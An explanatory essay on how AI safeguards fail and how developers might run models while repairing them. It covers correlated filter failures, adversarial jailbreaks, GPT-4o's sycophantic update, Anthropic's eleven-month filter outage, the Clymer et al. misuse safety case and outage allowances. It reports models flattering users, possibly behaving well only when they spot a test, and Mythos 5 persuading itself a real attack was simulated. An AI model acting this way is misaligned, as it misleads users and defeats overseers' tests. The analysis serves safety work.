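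Even with a number, the ratio could be far too small if the calculation assumed that safeguards fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 time in 10. The calculated risk is then 1 in 1,000, and applying the largest ratio, 9, raises it to 1 in 100. If 15% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail, the true risk is about 1 in 64, so this error alone exceeds the whole allowance. A developer would have to estimate the shared failures first, then apply the ratio to allow for other surprises.

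The ratios also depend on the system staying much the same while its record grows. NASA's researchers dropped the allowance only after about 125 flights. A popular AI model is used far more often than that in a day, which is enough to measure common failures such as a filter blocking harmless questions. But this use gives little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and the next model may have different weaknesses. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. Faster improvement makes any record go out of date sooner. Some experience still carries over, as it did from the Thor rocket to Delta, because developers can keep a filter or a test that worked.

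A more basic difference is that AI safeguards face adversaries. A person who wants to misuse a model looks for requests that its safeguards miss, whereas the load from a storm doesn't depend on where a building is weakest. If a filter catches 999 of 1,000 kinds of harmful request, its failure rate is 0.1% when requests arrive at random, but 100% against someone who has found the remaining kind. No margin ratio between 0 and 9 covers that gap. Anthropic cites "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers" as the reason it can't guarantee its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

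Developers can measure this danger to some extent by searching for weaknesses themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for testing its biological-weapons filters. The company concluded that the system had met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined ability of the outside testers it paid to find weaknesses between April and September 2026. Such a search shows how hard it is to find a weakness, which is more useful against an adversary than an average failure rate, but it can't show that none remain.

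NASA's general lesson still seems to apply. In its records, new technology and time pressure were associated with larger surprises, and AI developers have plenty of both. That is a reason to want a large margin, although we can't tell from the rocket data how large it should be.

### The case for layered protection

Dung and Mai still favour layered safeguards despite the overlaps they found. They argue that no single technique is reliable enough, so a developer who rejects layers has no better option. They quote the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which found that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

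Layers can also protect against failures that nobody listed, as the vessel's relief valve does. If refusal training fails for an unknown reason, account monitoring may still detect that a customer is gathering the parts of a weapon. An access limit protects against misuse by anyone it keeps out, regardless of how the model would have responded. These layers add more protection than another filter would because they use different information. They protect less against a model that acts harmfully on its own inside the company, where it may have broad access and no customer account to suspend.

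A developer can set out how much it relies on each layer in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach. It claims that undiscovered severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" and, separately, that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company therefore relies much more on the fault being absent than on its safeguards containing it.

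Four claims support the first, each with a weaker verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce problems, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they do not share a flaw. One possible flaw, listed among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could undermine both the assessment of its behaviour and the experience with earlier models.

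A reviewer can ask the developer to run all the safeguard layers on the same set of harmful requests, record which layers stop each one, and report how many get past every layer. The reviewer then doesn't have to assume that the layers fail independently, at least for the kinds of request in the set. For kinds of harm that nobody thought to include, the reviewer can assume that one layer has failed completely and ask what the others would still stop.

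## Running an AI system while its safeguards are repaired

When a developer finds that a safeguard has stopped working, people are usually using the model, and the developer has to decide whether to keep it running. The repair period has four parts. Discovery lasts from the start of the fault until somebody notices it. Containment limits the harm quickly, for example by blocking an account or switching off a feature. Correction removes the fault, and verification confirms that the safeguard works again everywhere it should.

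### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and reinforcing those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also included other changes, and each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A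 review that assesses each change separately can miss such combined effects, as can a failure analysis that examines parts individually.

Before the release, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the release tests, which did not measure sycophancy, had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

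| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version |
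| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version; paying users are due to get it later that day |

The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Discovery took about three days, containment a few hours and correction about one more day. Changing the system prompt was a sensible interim measure because it was much faster than replacing the model. OpenAI says the change removed much of the harm but gives no figures. The company spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

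This repair period was short because ordinary users could see the fault and OpenAI still had an earlier version whose behaviour it knew. When a filter silently stops working, however, users don't notice, and reverting to an earlier model may not help because that model may depend on the same filter.

OpenAI then changed its release process, saying it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the numerical results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to announce even subtle changes. These measures should help OpenAI catch a faulty update before release or soon afterwards. Neither account includes a limit on how long a faulty version may stay in service once somebody notices the fault.

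### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

A much longer failure began at Anthropic the following month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day.

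The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have passed suspicious conversations to a reviewer. This was a common-cause failure of two safeguards, and the logging should have revealed that the blocking was off. FirstEnergy's operators had the same problem in 2003, when their alarm program stalled and the lack of alarms looked the same as normal operation.

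Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-level attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them. Its February 2026 risk assessment, published while the filters were still off, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the company found the gap only after that assessment.

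Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had either a harmful or a harmless purpose.

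This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Claude Sonnet 5 recognising harmful messages. Staff could test this by hiding known harmful messages in the data and measuring what share the model finds. This is a better check than reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. If staff read 3,000 and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 was harmful, which still allows for up to 133,000 harmful exchanges.

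A second incident on the same platforms was discovered slowly, though Anthropic responded fast. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without blocking by the biological classifiers. After an outsider tipped it off in April 2026, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Those 90 minutes were less than half a percent of the two weeks, so even an instant response would barely have shortened the exposure.

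These cases do not show that Anthropic has more such failures than other developers, because Anthropic chose to publish them and, according to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it has other, similar problems it does not know about.

### Finding the fault sooner

Anthropic said in 2025 that it looks for weaknesses by running more powerful classifiers on past conversations, paying outsiders who report jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse), and hiring firms that watch public forums and black markets. Most of this effort goes into finding ways through a filter that is running. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suggests that someone who gets past the classifiers may well have gone around them rather than through them.

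A developer can detect a missing filter by testing every route to the model daily with a harmless message that the filter is supposed to block. The system raises an alarm if the model answers or if no record of the block appears. On the contractor platforms, such a test could have cut discovery from eleven months to a day. But the list of routes would have had to include those platforms, and Anthropic's February assessment had left them out. A safer design refuses any request without proof that the filter has checked it, so a forgotten route stops working and somebody will notice.

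Extra monitoring by people is hard to extend to millions of conversations. Thezvi describes one example, Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use. A second stage of automated review there reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. A developer who plans to keep a model running under extra monitoring should first measure how much the whole process catches.

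In a third group of incidents, some of the environments where Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities were not sealed off from the real internet as they were supposed to be. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter to the company that nobody noticed the first of these incidents, in April 2026, for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, the model, Mythos 5, recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

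Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand or a newer classifier was ready. Pausing was easier than it would be for a public product because no customers depended on the training.

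### How long a developer has to respond

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to calculate how long a developer can take to respond. In its example, a developer's model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and the developer must show that its safeguards keep the risk below a set threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

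The developer first pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long that takes. The calculation then treats safeguards as a delay. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower p(t), because part of the time now goes on getting past them. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, which leaves the risk that the model adds.

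Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. Safeguards add 40 days, for a total of 60. Suppose also that half of those who try will spend 20 days on it, only one in 20 will spend 60, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. The safeguards then cut the share of people who succeed from 5% to 0.5% without making any single request impossible.

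For the same reason, the risk does not jump as soon as a safeguard fails. Someone who starts on the day of the failure still needs 20 days, although people already partway through will finish sooner. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which someone releases a jailbreak that works on every request and the safeguards become useless overnight. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold.

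Their imaginary developer therefore promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards throughout and restricts access to the model if it cannot repair them in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

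The calculation resembles the risk-informed time limits for nuclear plants, and it depends just as much on what the model includes. If the risk passes the threshold after three months and a fix may take one month, the developer has about two months to notice the fault. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months, but the simulation describes a public product, so it doesn't establish that the risk on the contractor platforms passed any particular threshold. Still, the promise to respond within a month protects people only if someone is checking the part of the system where the fault occurs.

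The example safety case also barely covers a developer disabling a safeguard by accident. Its claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. At Anthropic, an internal setting was enough to disable a safeguard. A developer who used this safety case would have to add evidence that the filters are running on every route.

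### An invented example of an outage allowance

A developer can also limit how long an outage lasts by capping the number of extra harmful requests that succeed. In an invented example, people send a model 2,000 harmful requests a day, and 0.1% of them, or two a day, normally succeed. While a filter is impaired, 5% succeed, or 100 a day, which is 98 more than usual. If the developer accepts at most 500 extra successes from one outage, it will reach that limit in about five days (500/98).

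If attackers learn of the fault and harmful requests rise tenfold, to 20,000 a day, about 1,000 succeed each day and the allowance lasts half a day. If attackers learn of it only after three days, 294 of the 500 in the allowance are already used, and the remaining 206 last about five hours.

These times depend heavily on which option the operator chooses during the repair. The table is based on three assumptions: extra monitoring stops half of the harmful requests that would otherwise succeed, restricting the model to verified customers removes nine in ten harmful requests, and an older version with its own working filter lets 0.3% of harmful requests succeed.

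| Option | Extra successes a day | How long 500 lasts | If harmful requests rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 98 | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Continue with extra monitoring | 48 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Restrict to verified customers | 8 | 2 months | 5 days |
| Return to the older version | 4 | 4 months | 9 days |
| Withdraw the model | None | No limit | No limit |

On these figures, extra monitoring only doubles the time available, while restricting access or going back a version gives the developer long enough for a careful repair. This ranking could change, because going back achieves nothing if the older version has the same faulty filter, and restricting access removes very little of the misuse if it comes from verified customers, as it could have on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

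Withdrawing the system is the safest option against misuse, but legitimate users lose the service. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o rollback that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A developer can often switch off only the affected subject or function instead. If a biology filter fails, the developer could block all advanced biology questions for a few days and leave everything else running. Some researchers would lose a useful tool, but far fewer people would be affected than if the whole model were withdrawn.

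The count of 500 also weights every success equally, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that serious harm requires sustained help. Five hundred answers could be enough for one determined person's whole project, but may do very little damage if spread across 500 curious people. So the developer should also limit how much help any single account can get during the outage, though someone with several accounts could get around this limit.

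### Why attackers shorten the time available

A broken channel does not make the pressure in the heated vessel climb more often, so the risk of running during a repair grows roughly in proportion to the repair's length. This does not hold when an AI system faces attackers, because more of them may try once they hear of a weakness, and they can send the kinds of request that now succeed. If 20,000 requests arrive each day and half of them succeed instead of 5%, the allowance of 500 is used up in 72 minutes.

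Software security gives some idea of how quickly attackers act. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Five days is still probably too long to assume when planning now, because AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. A published jailbreak may also need no further work, since anyone can copy it.

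Clymer and colleagues assume that releasing a jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This is the weakest assumption in their simulation, since the release is likely to attract people. But more attempts would not necessarily shorten the simulation's three months in proportion. If ten times as many people start a project that takes 20 days, none of them finishes before day 20. The assumption is a bigger problem where a single answer is enough to cause harm.

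Announcing a fault before it is repaired can make it worse by helping people exploit it. OpenAI could discuss GPT-4o's sycophancy openly because nobody was trying to exploit it. When a filter is impaired, it is usually better to contain the fault before publishing it, but to immediately tell those who can help, such as a regulator or another developer with the same filter. Secrecy is a poor substitute for containment, because people who find the weakness themselves may exploit it without telling the developer.

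### Correcting the weakness and checking the correction

Some weaknesses can be fixed quickly once someone has seen an example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied filters that learn from newly observed jailbreaks. Their method takes one example of a technique, has a language model write many similar ones, and trains the filter on them. In their tests, the best version cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants that differed more from the example by a factor of more than 15.

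For the invented filter, a factor of 15 would reduce the attack success rate from 5% to about 0.33%. It would then take more than three months to reach 500 extra successes. That is a large gain from a single example, but the factor comes from a test with known techniques, and a real attacker can keep changing the method. The factor also doesn't include the time taken to notice the first example. Retraining doesn't help while a filter is switched off, as Anthropic's was.

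Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer goes further and retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. But frequent updates can introduce new faults. OpenAI's sycophantic model came from an update that had passed the company's tests, so each daily update needs a quick test for side effects and an earlier version to fall back on.

Testing should start with the original weakness, then cover variations written by people who did not design the fix. The developer also needs to confirm that the filter runs on every route, records what it blocks, and does not refuse too many harmless requests. If customers cannot use the model for ordinary work, someone will be tempted to add an exemption, and an exemption disabled the filters on the contractor platforms.

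The developer also has to review conversations from the period when the safeguard was impaired, which is possible only if it kept them. Anthropic had no record of what its filters would have flagged, but it still had the raw transcripts and could search them with a newer model. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days could have searched only the last of the eleven months.

### Deadlines for reporting and limits on duration

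Recent rules on AI incidents set deadlines for telling the authorities. They differ in length and in what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
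| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with a start date of January 2027 | 72 hours |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, so discovering it late does not breach the deadline. The European code ties its deadlines to harm that has occurred. California's law mostly does the same, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Probably neither would require a developer to report a filter that was off for eleven months without any known misuse.

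These deadlines also apply to the report, not the repair. A developer could notify California on the fifteenth day and still have the safeguard out of service on the sixteenth. In the invented example, the allowance would have run out ten days before the report was due.

Developers' own policies might fill this gap. GovAI reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety rules commits the company to maintain certain protections, including classifiers, once its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Read literally, a commitment to maintain a safeguard allows no outage, but it gives staff no guidance for when the safeguard is already broken. In that situation, a reactor's operators have an allowed outage time, which sets out what they must do and by when. Clymer and colleagues' figure of one month is closer to such a limit, but it is for a hypothetical developer.

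A usable limit would name the safeguard, the longest time it may be impaired, and the restriction that takes effect automatically when that time is up. The limit should be shorter if outsiders know of the fault. Since the start of a fault is often unknown, staff should count from the last successful test, not from when they noticed the problem. With daily tests, this makes a difference of a day at most. On the contractor platforms, the outage would have counted as eleven months old on the day it was found, and the restriction would have applied at once.
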